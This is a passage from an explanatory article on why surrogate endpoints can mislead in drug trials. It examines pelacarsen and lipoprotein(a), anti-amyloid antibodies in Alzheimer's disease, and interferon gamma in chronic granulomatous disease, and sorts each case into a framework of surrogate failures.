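Pelacarsen, which Novartis developed, reduces the amount of apolipoprotein(a) the liver makes. To make the protein, a liver cell first copies the *LPA* gene into messenger RNA, which carries the instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Pelacarsen is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that binds to a matching part of that messenger RNA. A sugar tag steers the drug into liver cells. Once the drug binds, an enzyme called RNase H cuts the messenger RNA, and the cell breaks it down. With less apolipoprotein(a), the liver releases fewer Lp(a) particles.

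Tsimikas, Karwatowska-Prokopczuk and colleagues, in *Lipoprotein(a) Reduction in Persons with Cardiovascular Disease*, had tested several doses of the drug in 286 patients. The number of Lp(a) particles fell by 35% at the lowest dose and by 80% at the highest. The harmful oxidised phospholipids they carry also fell, according to the review *Lipoprotein(a) and Cardiovascular Disease*.

### The Lp(a)HORIZON trial

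The outcomes trial, Lp(a)HORIZON, enrolled patients who had had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke, or who had symptoms from narrowed leg arteries. All had an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL. *Pelacarsen and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with High Lipoprotein(a)* (Cho, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) reports on 8,322 patients who received monthly injections of either 80 mg of pelacarsen or a placebo. The researchers counted cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and urgent procedures to reopen the heart's arteries.

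Pelacarsen had the expected effect on the surrogate. Gesund.at's *Pelacarsen senkt Lp(a), verhindert aber keine Herz-Kreislauf-Ereignisse* (2026), a report for Austrian doctors, gives a median Lp(a) of 236 nmol/L at the start. A year later the median was 64.4 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233.4 nmol/L on placebo. (Laboratories report Lp(a) either by mass, in mg/dL, or by number of particles, in nmol/L.)

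Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the patients on pelacarsen and 12.1% of those on placebo had a major event. The hazard ratio was 1.02 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.15) overall and 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) among patients who started with an Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL.

The trial was large enough to make this result informative. According to the review *RNA-Based Therapies for Lipoprotein(a) Reduction*, the investigators planned to analyse the results after about 993 events, which gives a trial roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 16%. Cho and colleagues' confidence interval excludes reductions greater than 10% in similar patients over a similar period.

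### Where the explanations fit

The earlier equation helps sort the proposed explanations. In it, the effect on the outcome equals b times the effect on the surrogate, plus the direct effect g. The table adds two possibilities that follow from the four failures: a partial benefit too small to detect and a hidden harm from the drug.

| Possible explanation | What it changes in the equation | Matching failure |
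|---|---|---|
| Lifelong exposure had already damaged the arteries | b is smaller for late treatment than for a lifelong difference | None |
| Treatment was too short | b grows with the years of treatment | None |
| LDL was already very low | b is smaller in patients on good background treatment | None |
| Many patients stopped the drug | The surrogate changes less than planned | None |
| Lp(a) did not fall far enough | The surrogate changes too little, or b is zero above some threshold | None |
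| Other pathways cause most of the events | b is small | B |
| Lp(a) is not the active cause | b is zero | A |
| Pelacarsen also causes harm | g is harmful | D |

The diagrams by Fleming and DeMets show what causes what, but not how long a cause takes to act or how much of it is needed. The arrow from the surrogate to the outcome looks the same whether the surrogate changes at birth or at age 60. If Lp(a) causes plaque over several decades, it is on the disease's causal pathway, so failure A does not apply. Failure B does not quite apply either, because it concerns other pathways that continue despite treatment. Here the harm would have come through Lp(a) itself, before treatment began.

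Low LDL is a borderline case. In patients on statins, the drug, the surrogate and the disease are the same as before and only the other prescriptions differ, though one could redraw the diagram for these patients and call the result failure A or B. Fleming and Powers allowed for effects too small or too brief to matter, but treated these as a problem that can arise even in the ideal case, separately from the four failures.

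### Late treatment and short treatment

Almudena Castro, a cardiologist in Madrid, argued in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that living with high Lp(a) from birth is very different from lowering it with a drug at 60, after plaque has formed.

If risk depends on total exposure, meaning the Lp(a) level multiplied by the years a person has lived with it, then the genetic studies compared people whose exposures differed far more than those of the people in the trial. A 60-year-old with a constant level of 236 nmol/L who receives placebo for 4.7 years ends with a total of roughly 15,300 nmol/L-years. The same person on pelacarsen, with a level of 64 nmol/L during those years, ends with about 14,500, which is only 5% less. Someone born with a level of 64 nmol/L would have a total 73% lower than the person on placebo by the same age.

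The evidence on LDL is a problem for this argument. By the same arithmetic, statins should do very little for a 60-year-old, but they prevent many heart attacks at that age. By the rule from LDL trials quoted earlier, a reduction of 38 mg/dL cuts events by 22%. In the genetic data, a lifelong difference of about that size is associated with roughly 50% lower odds of a heart attack. Late treatment therefore achieves a little under half of what a lifelong difference does, far more than expected from total exposure alone. Timing can explain Lp(a)HORIZON only if late treatment works much less well for Lp(a) than for LDL. That would be true if Lp(a) mattered mainly while plaque was forming and LDL continued to matter afterwards, but the trial did not test this.

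A treatment period of 4.7 years is also not short for a cholesterol trial. REVEAL, the anacetrapib trial, found a 9% reduction in coronary events in about four years from a modest fall in non-HDL cholesterol. Even so, the pelacarsen trial could have missed a delayed benefit. If pelacarsen did nothing for two years and then prevented 15% of events, the average reduction over 4.7 years would be about 9%, which is just inside the confidence interval. The reported hazard ratio of 1.02 does not suggest such a benefit.

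### Very low LDL

The patients in Lp(a)HORIZON had unusually good treatment for their other risk factors. Gesund.at reports a mean LDL of 65 mg/dL, with 95% of patients on statins, more than half also on ezetimibe and 11% on a PCSK9 inhibitor. Perhaps Lp(a) is harmful mainly in combination with high LDL, so lowering Lp(a) adds little once LDL is under control.

Observational data seem to count against this. Among patients whose treated LDL was 77 mg/dL or less, those with an Lp(a) above 50 mg/dL still had a 38% higher risk of cardiovascular disease than the others (interval 6% to 79%). Lp(a)HORIZON also had enough events to prevent, since about one in eight patients on placebo had one.

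But the higher risk at low LDL may come from plaque that formed during the decades when these patients had high Lp(a) and untreated LDL, so it does not prove that Lp(a) is still doing harm. Finding out whether background treatment explains why lowering Lp(a) did not prevent heart attacks requires a trial that lowers Lp(a) in people with higher LDL.

### Patients who stopped, and the size of the reduction

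About 21% of the patients assigned to pelacarsen stopped taking it early. The investigators still counted them in the pelacarsen group, as is standard, because patients who stop a drug may differ from those who continue. Including them makes a working drug look weaker than it is. If a fifth of the patients had received no benefit, a true reduction of 20% would have appeared as a reduction of about 16%, which the trial's results rule out. Stopping could hide a true reduction of up to about 13%, or less if many of the patients took the drug for years before they stopped.

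An insufficient dose is another common explanation, and European Biotechnology's *Novartis’ Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* leaves open whether Lp(a) is the wrong target or needs a larger reduction. The review *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction* points to genetic and population analyses that suggested, before the trial, that the reduction would have to be large. But pelacarsen did produce a large reduction. The medians in the two groups differed by 169 nmol/L after a year, and the median on pelacarsen was about half of 125 nmol/L, a common cut-off for a high level.

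A drug that lowered Lp(a) by 95% would reduce the median from 236 to about 12 nmol/L and widen the gap between the groups to about 220 nmol/L, some 30% more than pelacarsen achieved. If the benefit is proportional to the fall in Lp(a), and pelacarsen's benefit was at most 10%, the stronger drug would prevent at most about 13% of events. A much greater benefit would require a threshold, where lowering Lp(a) does little until it falls below perhaps 50 nmol/L. The genetic and observational evidence gives no obvious reason to expect such a threshold, since risk already differs between people with high and moderate levels.

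Patients with the highest Lp(a) did no better than the rest, although the same percentage reduction removes more particles when the starting level is higher. This comparison provides little evidence about whether larger reductions in Lp(a) work better, because the results for these patients and for the whole trial rest on nearly the same evidence. The confidence interval for these patients is only slightly wider than the one for the whole trial, which implies that they had most of the events.

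### The wrong target, or a hidden harm

Lp(a) may not be the active cause. If so, it belongs with HDL under failure A, and pelacarsen lowered a marker that does not itself cause heart disease. This is the simplest reading of the trial, but it does not explain the genetic evidence. Variants in the gene for apolipoprotein(a) are associated with more heart disease, so something about the protein or the particle probably contributes to it. Defenders of HDL could argue that the drugs changed the quantity of HDL without improving what the particles do. A similar argument is harder to make for Lp(a), because pelacarsen removes the particles along with the oxidised phospholipids they carry.

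Failure D would explain why the trial found no benefit even if lowering Lp(a) does prevent events. For example, pelacarsen might prevent 15% of events through Lp(a) and cause about as many through some other action. But it would be a coincidence for the benefit and the harm to cancel almost exactly. Pelacarsen also showed no warning sign like the higher blood pressure and aldosterone on torcetrapib. Castro noted that patients on pelacarsen had slightly fewer serious adverse events than those on placebo.

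Failure B remains possible in a mild form. Lp(a) may be one of several causes of heart attacks in these patients, but account for too few of them for the trial to detect an effect. For example, a true reduction of 5% is well inside the confidence interval. A reduction of that size would matter to biologists, but few health systems would pay for a monthly injection that prevented one event in twenty.

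### From a lifelong difference to a few years of treatment

Before the trial, the argument for pelacarsen was roughly that people born with lower Lp(a) have fewer heart attacks and pelacarsen lowers Lp(a), so people who take it will have fewer heart attacks. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion follows only if lowering Lp(a) for a few years late in life gives a useful share of the benefit of having low Lp(a) from birth.

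Mendelian randomization does not test that assumption. A study can meet all the method's usual conditions and correctly estimate b for a lifelong difference, but that b can still be wrong for a drug trial. Prentice raised a similar possibility in 1989, that lowering a risk factor may never fully undo the harm from earlier exposure.

Castro thinks genetics is better at ruling out drug targets than at identifying good ones. If a lifelong difference in a marker has no effect on a disease, a few years of treatment are unlikely to have one, so a null genetic result is a strong argument against a drug. A positive result is a weaker argument in favour, because the harm may already be done by the time treatment starts. Trials of several kinds of LDL-lowering drug had shown that treatment could still prevent heart attacks in middle-aged and older patients, but there were no such trials for Lp(a).

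Lp(a) is still useful for predicting risk, even if lowering it does not prevent heart attacks. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the researchers still urge everyone to have their level measured. Doctors can then treat LDL and other risk factors more aggressively in people with high Lp(a).

### What olpasiran and lepodisiran could settle

Outcome trials of two stronger drugs, olpasiran and lepodisiran, were still running in November 2026 and had not reported results. Both are small interfering RNAs, which destroy the messenger RNA for apolipoprotein(a), as pelacarsen does, but by a different mechanism. PACE-CME's *Baseline Lp(a) does not affect Lp(a) reduction achieved with olpasiran in ASCVD* reports that olpasiran lowered Lp(a) by more than 95% at doses of 75 mg or more every 12 weeks. Lepodisiran lowered Lp(a) by up to 95% in an earlier trial, summarised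 in the American College of Cardiology's *A Study of Lepodisiran in Participants With Elevated Lipoprotein(a)* (2025).

A trial in patients with established disease would test the dose explanation most directly. If olpasiran prevents heart attacks in patients similar to those in Lp(a)HORIZON, either the extra reduction matters or pelacarsen itself causes harm. If olpasiran also fails, both explanations become much less likely. Trials of dalcetrapib and evacetrapib similarly tested whether torcetrapib's failure was specific to that drug. But all three Lp(a) drugs remove the same protein, so a second failure would not rule out harm from losing apolipoprotein(a) itself.

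Testing the timing explanation requires people with healthier arteries. Blaha (2026), in *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, a lecture from before the pelacarsen result, covers plans for an olpasiran trial in people who have not had a heart attack or stroke. Success would still be hard to interpret, because these people would probably have higher LDL as well as less plaque, and either difference could explain it. The investigators could partly separate the two by comparing participants who have similar amounts of plaque but different LDL levels. Castro adds that a drug that worked in this group would need to be compared directly with statins, which might protect the same people more.

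Mishra (2026), in *Trial Tuesday*, a column for the drug industry, sees little hope for the other Lp(a) drugs after the full pelacarsen results. A failed trial in people without established disease would damage the Lp(a) hypothesis more than Lp(a)HORIZON did, but even those people would have had decades of exposure to Lp(a) before treatment. To match the genetic evidence, a trial would have to start treatment in childhood and continue it for most of a lifetime.

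## Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease: one pathway among several

Several drugs can remove most of the amyloid, a protein deposit, from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. People who receive the best of these drugs still decline about two-thirds to three-quarters as fast as people on placebo. Failure B would explain this limited benefit: the disease acts through several pathways, and the drugs affect only the one involving amyloid. The case for failure B is stronger here than for Lp(a), but researchers dispute both how much the drugs help and why they don't help more.

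### Plaques, tangles and the amyloid hypothesis

Nerve cells make a large protein that enzymes cut into shorter pieces. One piece, amyloid-beta, tends to clump, and the clumps build up between the cells as plaques. Doctors can see plaques on a PET scan after injecting a tracer that sticks to them. They often report the amount in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 is typical of a brain with Alzheimer's disease.

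According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up sets off the rest of the disease. Another protein, tau, forms tangles inside nerve cells, the cells lose their connections and die, and memory fails. Genetics supports the idea that amyloid can start this process. In some families, people who inherit mutations that change how their cells make amyloid-beta develop Alzheimer's disease in middle age. This is good evidence that amyloid is on a causal pathway, so failure A is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

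The hypothesis does not specify how much of the later damage still depends on amyloid. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* examines the view that Alzheimer's is a tau disease driven by amyloid. If amyloid keeps driving the tau disease, a single chain leads from amyloid through tau to dementia, and removing the amyloid should stop most of the decline. But tau may also spread by itself, and inflammation and damaged blood vessels may harm nerve cells whether or not plaques are present. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) lists all three as subjects for future research. Each process that continues without amyloid would add an arrow that bypasses the surrogate, as in the diagram of failure B.

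### Blocking production

Merck's pill verubecestat reduces the brain's production of amyloid-beta by blocking an enzyme that helps to cut it from a larger protein. It lowered amyloid-beta in spinal fluid by more than half but removed little of the existing plaque. Merck tested it in 1,958 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, who declined as fast on the drug as on placebo over 78 weeks.

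A second trial enrolled 1,454 people at an earlier stage. It measured decline with the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), which a clinician scores from 0 to 18 after interviewing the patient and someone close to them about memory, judgement and daily life. Higher scores are worse. After two years, patients on the higher dose had worsened by 2.02 points, 28% more than the 1.58 points for patients on placebo.

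Failure D is a more likely explanation for the faster decline than failure B, since the enzyme verubecestat blocks also cuts other proteins that nerve cells use. The verubecestat trials are therefore weak evidence about amyloid itself, because the drug's other effects may have hidden a benefit from reducing amyloid production.

### Antibodies that clear plaque

Later drugs remove plaque that has already formed. Patients receive infusions of an antibody that binds to amyloid, and immune cells then clear it from the brain. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2022) describes the twin trials of the first such drug to reach the market. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues) and *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) report the trials of its two successors. All four trials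 enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and measured results after about 18 months.

| Drug and trial | Participants | Amyloid against placebo, centiloids | Share with a negative scan | CDR-SB against placebo, points | Slowing of decline | Brain swelling on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 1,638 | −64 | 48% | −0.39 | 22% | about 35% |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 1,647 | −54 | 31% | +0.03 | none | about 35% |
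| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 | −59 | 67% | −0.45 | 27% | 12.6% |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 1,736 | −88 | 80% | −0.67 | 36% | 24.0% |

A negative scan means amyloid has fallen below the level doctors count as abnormal, though the trials used slightly different cut-offs. The aducanumab figures are for the high dose. The donanemab figures for amyloid and decline cover the 1,182 participants with low or medium tau levels.

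Percentages can make the same benefit look larger or smaller. In the low and medium tau group, patients worsened by 1.20 points on donanemab and 1.88 on placebo, a 36% reduction. Among all participants, including those with high tau, patients worsened by 1.72 points on donanemab and 2.42 on placebo. The difference was about 0.7 points in both analyses, but the reduction among all participants was 29% because the placebo group declined faster.

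The benefit can also be expressed as a delay. Over 18 months in Clarity AD, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21. At a steady pace, the placebo group would have worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months, so by month 18 lecanemab had delayed decline by roughly five months.

Of the 205 donanemab patients with brain swelling on scans, 52 also had symptoms. Sims and colleagues report that three deaths on donanemab and one on placebo were considered related to treatment. The antibodies can also cause brain bleeds, which are usually very small. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports signs of bleeding on scans in 31.4% of donanemab patients.

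### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen stopped both trials of its drug aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Later that year, with more data, the high dose appeared to slow decline in EMERGE but not in ENGAGE, and Biogen decided to apply for approval (Hoffman, 2019, *New Analyses Suggest High-Dose Aducanumab Reduces Clinical Decline in Early Alzheimer Disease*).

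In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers reviewed these clinical results. None of them voted that EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, since a trial of the same design had found no benefit. The FDA nevertheless granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021, accepting the fall in amyloid as a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The advisers had not voted on this question. Three of them resigned in protest, as The Clinical Times reports.

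There was a biological rationale in 2021 for thinking amyloid "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, note that the evidence linking amyloid to cognition came from a fairly small cohort study. Nobody had shown that drugs with a larger effect on amyloid also had a larger effect on cognition. Earlier antibodies had failed, but several had removed no plaque, so their failures were not a fair test of the surrogate.

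Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and few people received it. Biogen withdrew the drug in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval required.

The surrogate mattered less in the approval of later drugs. Lecanemab also received accelerated approval in January 2023, but the FDA granted full approval six months later based on its clinical results, according to *Amyloid-beta antibody treatment in Alzheimer's disease*. The FDA refused donanemab accelerated approval because the safety data were insufficient, then approved it in July 2024 after the larger trial.

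### Does more thorough removal bring more benefit?

Defenders of the surrogate argue that removing amyloid slows decline if it is done early and thoroughly enough. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Ren and colleagues, who examined the trial-level association, meaning how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome across many trials. In 23 trials of seven antibodies, larger effects on amyloid went with larger effects on the CDR-SB. The fitted line had an intercept close to zero, so a drug that left amyloid unchanged would be expected to have almost no effect on the CDR-SB.

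That association is less secure than it appears. Ren and colleagues found only a weak association on a different cognitive scale, the ADAS-Cog, and no clear association on a third, the Mini Mental State Examination. They also could not establish it within the trials of any single drug without borrowing information from trials of the others. The seven antibodies bind different forms of amyloid, so the drugs that remove the most plaque may also differ in other ways that affect cognition.

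The table also supports the defenders in that the trials with more negative scans had larger clinical benefits. These ranged from no benefit in ENGAGE, where 31% of scans were negative, to 0.67 points for donanemab, where 80% were. The amount of amyloid removed predicts the results less well, since aducanumab in EMERGE removed slightly more than lecanemab but had a slightly smaller effect on the CDR-SB.

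Gantenerumab, another antibody, fits the same pattern. Santos and da Silva report that it removed 66 and 56 centiloids in its two trials, about as much as lecanemab. But even after more than two years, only about 27% of treated patients had a negative amyloid scan, and neither trial met its clinical goal. *Examining amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint through latent class analysis* suggests that the speed and completeness of removal explain such differences. That is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and with so few trials other explanations would fit nearly as well.

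Defenders also cite an analysis of 1,582 participants in the donanemab trial, summarised in epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer’s progression* (2025). The researchers divided participants into ten groups by the lowest amyloid level each reached after treatment began. Differences in amyloid accounted for 87% of the variation in CDR-SB decline between the groups.

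This figure overstates how well amyloid predicts one patient's outcome, because averaging over about 158 people removes most of the variation between individuals. The analysis also combined the donanemab and placebo patients. Donanemab patients reached much lower amyloid levels, so they would mostly be in the low-amyloid groups. If donanemab slowed decline by a route unrelated to plaque, those groups would still decline more slowly. As with HDL in the torcetrapib trial, patients were not randomly assigned to the levels they reached.

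### A difference patients may not notice

The most prominent criticism of the antibodies came in 2026 from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, covers 17 trials with 20,342 participants and calls the effect on cognition and dementia severity "trivial". The pooled benefit was equivalent to about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. In Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, Edo Richard, the review's senior author, cited an "absence of correlation between amyloid removal and clinical benefit" and urged researchers to explore other pathways.

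The pooled result can't support Richard's claim about amyloid removal. Santos and da Silva point out that four of the seven antibodies removed plaque incompletely or not at all, so an average over all seven does not test what happens when plaque is gone. The association that Ren and colleagues found on the CDR-SB also contradicts the claim.

But the critics can make much the same case with the two approved drugs alone. The smallest change on the CDR-SB that matters to a patient is estimated at about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment and 2 points in mild dementia, and the effects of lecanemab and donanemab are smaller than either. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* makes the same comparison on the main scale in donanemab's trial, which runs from 0 to 144. The trial's threshold for a meaningful change was 5 points in mild cognitive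 impairment and 9 in mild dementia, but the difference between donanemab and placebo among all participants was 2.92 points.

These thresholds are hard to meet in an 18-month trial. Placebo patients in Clarity AD worsened by only 1.66 points, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely would not have reached the 2-point threshold. A drug would have had to slow decline by 60% to reach even 1 point. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* also cautions that the thresholds describe change within one patient, whereas a trial reports a difference between averages. An average benefit of 0.45 points could mean a small benefit for everyone, or 1.8 points for a quarter of patients and nothing for the rest.

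The trials may also have misjudged the benefit. Swelling and infusion reactions can reveal who is receiving the drug, and the CDR-SB depends on the judgement of patients, relatives and clinicians. Santos and da Silva stress that nobody knows the size or direction of any resulting bias. A bias of only 0.2 points in the drug's favour would account for almost half of lecanemab's apparent benefit.

Regulators have also disagreed. The European Medicines Agency first rejected both drugs, then authorised them for people who do not carry two copies of *APOE4*, a gene variant that increases the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and brain swelling. In England, draft guidance in 2025 recommended neither drug for routine use, but the authorities reopened the question in March 2026 after appeals.

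### Why failure B predicts a large change in amyloid and a small benefit

In failure B, the surrogate's effect on the outcome (b in the earlier equation) is smaller than the developers assumed, because other pathways cause part of the decline.

Clarity AD provides a rough estimate of how much of the decline amyloid is responsible for. At the end of the trial, amyloid averaged 23 centiloids in patients on lecanemab and about 82 in patients on placebo, a reduction of about 72%. Decline slowed by 27%, but it should have slowed by about 72% if all of it depended on the current amount of amyloid. By this estimate, amyloid is responsible for about 38% of the decline (27 divided by 72), and other pathways for the remaining 62%.

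But amyloid took time to fall by 72%. If it fell steadily over the 18 months, the average reduction during the trial was 36%, and amyloid would account for 75% of the decline. A small benefit at 18 months is therefore compatible with amyloid causing most of the decline or well under half of it.

The two estimates lead to different predictions for later years, when amyloid stays low. If amyloid causes 75% of the decline, treated patients should then decline at a little under half the untreated rate. If it causes 38%, they should decline at almost three-quarters of that rate.

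The companies have followed patients for three years. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2025) reports that the benefit grew, and Santos and da Silva put the difference from an outside comparison group at 1.2 points. This is less than twice the difference at 18 months, so it is no evidence that the percentage slowing increased. Failure B also predicts a growing benefit in points, since even a constant 30% slowing widens the gap in points each year.

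Santos and da Silva also describe a modelling study in which patients treated from the start declined faster during the extensions than before, at close to the rate of the original placebo group. This favours the smaller role for amyloid. But Alzheimer's disease often speeds up as it progresses, and neither extension kept a randomised group on placebo throughout, so it is uncertain how fast untreated patients would have declined in those years.

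Brain scans and blood tests provide more direct evidence about the other pathways. *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer’s disease* reports that donanemab made no significant difference to tau on PET scans. In the analysis of ten groups, amyloid levels also showed no relation to neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. Both findings fit failure B, in which damage continues after the plaques have gone. Yet people with less amyloid had less of an abnormal form of tau in their blood, so the tau pathway is probably not fully independent of amyloid.

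Failure D could also make the benefit small, if harm from swelling cancels part of a larger benefit from removing amyloid. This may happen in people with two copies of *APOE4*. About 41% of them had swelling on donanemab, compared with 16% of people with no copies. For this group, *Clinical efficacy of anti‐amyloid antibodies in apolipoprotein E ε4 homozygotes* finds that the data favour no benefit over some benefit by almost three to one for donanemab and five to one for lecanemab. But their disease may also respond less to treatment, and the trials can't separate the two explanations.

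Whichever explanation is right, amyloid seems to be a partly valid surrogate that predicts the direction of the clinical effect but not its size. One analysis that Santos and da Silva cite estimates that removing 10 centiloids reduces worsening on the CDR-SB by about 0.06 points during a trial. At that rate, removing 100 centiloids would reduce it by 0.6 points. An FDA reviewer who knew only that a new antibody cleared plaque could reasonably expect some benefit, but would need to know how large it was to decide whether it justified a one-in-four chance of brain swelling.

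### Tests of the other pathways

If other pathways cause much of the decline, a drug that blocks one of them should help. Diranersen reduces production of tau, much as pelacarsen reduces production of apolipoprotein(a). *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that in a mid-stage trial, patients on the 60 mg dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than patients initially assigned to placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the CDR-SB, more than either approved antibody achieved in 18 months.

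The result is promising but preliminary. It is unclear why higher doses did no better (Bell, 2026, *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*), and focusing on the best of several doses tends to exaggerate a drug's effect.

Even a confirmed benefit from diranersen would not prove failure B, because lowering tau should help whether tau is a separate pathway or a later link in a single chain that begins with amyloid. Giving patients both tau-lowering and amyloid-removing drugs would be more informative. In patients whose tau production is already very low, removing amyloid should still help if the pathways are separate, but add little if there is only one chain.

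The strongest evidence against failure B would be an antibody that clears amyloid and prevents most of the decline. A trial of solanezumab in people with amyloid but no symptoms did not test this, because the drug did not clear plaque. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* reports no cognitive benefit after 240 weeks, but amyloid rose in both groups, and the drug reduced the increase by only 7.7 centiloids. At 0.06 points per 10 centiloids, the expected benefit was about 0.05 points, far too small for a trial to detect.

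Two trials in people without symptoms are testing drugs that do clear plaque, donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3) and lecanemab (AHEAD 3–45). Neither trial had reported results by September 2026. If the treated participants stay well while those on placebo decline, tangles, inflammation and damaged blood vessels can't be doing much harm independently of amyloid at that stage. The small benefit in people who already have symptoms would then look more like the effect of late treatment, which was also a possible explanation for Lp(a). If amyloid falls to normal levels and treated participants still decline almost as fast as those on placebo, failure B will be much harder to dispute.

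## Interferon gamma and SGLT2 inhibitors: benefits the surrogate does not register

Researchers who relied on HDL cholesterol, Lp(a) and amyloid expected more benefit than patients received. In failure C, patients receive a real benefit that the surrogate doesn't reflect. The standard example is a trial of interferon gamma in a rare immune disease. The investigators first planned to measure only surrogates. If they had, they would have rejected a drug that prevented more than half of serious infections.

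### Chronic granulomatous disease

White blood cells called phagocytes engulf bacteria and fungi and kill them, partly with superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen made by the enzyme NADPH oxidase. In chronic granulomatous disease, which affects about one person in 200,000, an inherited mutation disables the enzyme. The phagocytes still swallow microbes but often fail to kill them, so patients have repeated infections of the lungs, skin, liver and bones. Kuhns, Alvord and colleagues (2010), in *Residual NADPH Oxidase and Survival in Chronic Granulomatous Disease*, put the risk of death at 1 to 5% a year.

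Interferon gamma is a protein the body uses to activate phagocytes. In *Partial Correction of the Phagocyte Defect* (1988), Ezekowitz, Dinauer and colleagues gave four patients an injection of it on each of two consecutive days. The patients' cells then made five to ten times as much superoxide and killed proportionately more bacteria. In two patients, both measurements reached the normal range.

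Superoxide therefore looked like an excellent surrogate. Patients get infections because they lack it, and the drug seemed to restore it. Kuhns and colleagues later linked it to survival. They ranked 227 patients by how much superoxide their cells could still make, and the quarter who made the least died at about 5.5 times the rate of the quarter who made the most. The confidence interval is wide (1.6 to 19) because only 25 patients died. Since the amount depends mainly on which mutation a person inherits, the comparison resembles Mendelian randomization. It suggests that superoxide affects survival, so b in the earlier equation is probably large.

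### The trial and its redesign

According to Fleming and DeMets, the investigators originally planned to measure only superoxide production and bacterial killing. The plan was tempting because laboratory tests can show a change within days, whereas counting infections in such a rare disease requires recruiting at many hospitals and following patients for months. Before the trial began, however, they redesigned it around serious infections and kept the laboratory tests as additional measurements.

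*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reports on 128 patients with a median age of 15, who received injections of interferon gamma or placebo three times a week for up to a year. Serious infections were those that required a hospital stay and antibiotics by injection or drip. At least one serious infection occurred in 14 of 63 patients (22%) on interferon gamma and 30 of 65 (46%) on placebo. Some patients had several, bringing the totals to 20 infections on interferon gamma and 56 on placebo, or 63% fewer per patient on the drug. Fleming and DeMets give the fall in the rate of serious infections as 70%.

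Superoxide production did not change significantly, and Fleming and DeMets add that the drug had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. Under the original design, the investigators would have concluded that interferon gamma does not correct the defect and would probably have abandoned the drug. At the rates in the trial, 100 patients would have about 86 serious infections on placebo and 32 on the drug, so abandoning it would have meant about 54 more serious infections for every 100 patients.

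The first four patients may have responded so well because their enzyme still worked a little. Laboratory work at the time had found that interferon gamma raised superoxide production in cells with some working enzyme, and the early studies included patients of this kind. Most patients have less working enzyme to boost. The 1991 trial enrolled patients with all forms of the disease, and the drug prevented infections whether the mutation was on the X chromosome or elsewhere.

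### How interferon gamma might prevent infections

Interferon gamma may work through a pathway that doesn't involve superoxide, or the superoxide tests may have been too insensitive to show its effect. Either would count as failure C.

Ordinary superoxide tests may be too insensitive to detect the drug's benefit, because tiny amounts of superoxide seem to matter. Kuhns and colleagues ran their test for an hour to make it more sensitive. The lowest quarter of patients made less than 1 nanomole per million cells per hour and the third quarter made about 2, yet the death rate in the lowest quarter was more than four times as high. A drug that added 1 nanomole might therefore save lives without a change that an ordinary test could detect. The effect could also be confined to a few cells. The history *Chronic Granulomatous Disease; fundamental stages in our understanding of CGD* reports that in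 some treated patients, between 1% and 20% of one type of phagocyte began to make superoxide. An average over all phagocytes could easily hide that change.

There is also direct evidence for another pathway. *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function* (Ambruso, Briones and colleagues, 2025) tested blood from nine patients, taken while they were off the drug and again after four doses. Bacterial killing improved in six of them, but only three made any detectable superoxide after treatment, and the two measurements were unrelated. The treated cells contained more nitric oxide, which also kills microbes, and switched on genes for several antimicrobial proteins.

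Ambruso and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms may contribute. With nine patients, no placebo group and dozens of measurements, the study can suggest pathways but not establish how much each one matters. Their superoxide test was also less sensitive than the hour-long one, so it could have missed a small rise. The improvement in killing is interesting because killing was the other surrogate in the original plan. It is closer to the outcome than superoxide and should reflect any mechanism these cells use to kill bacteria. If the 1991 trial missed a real improvement in killing, the problem was the test used rather than the choice of killing as a surrogate.

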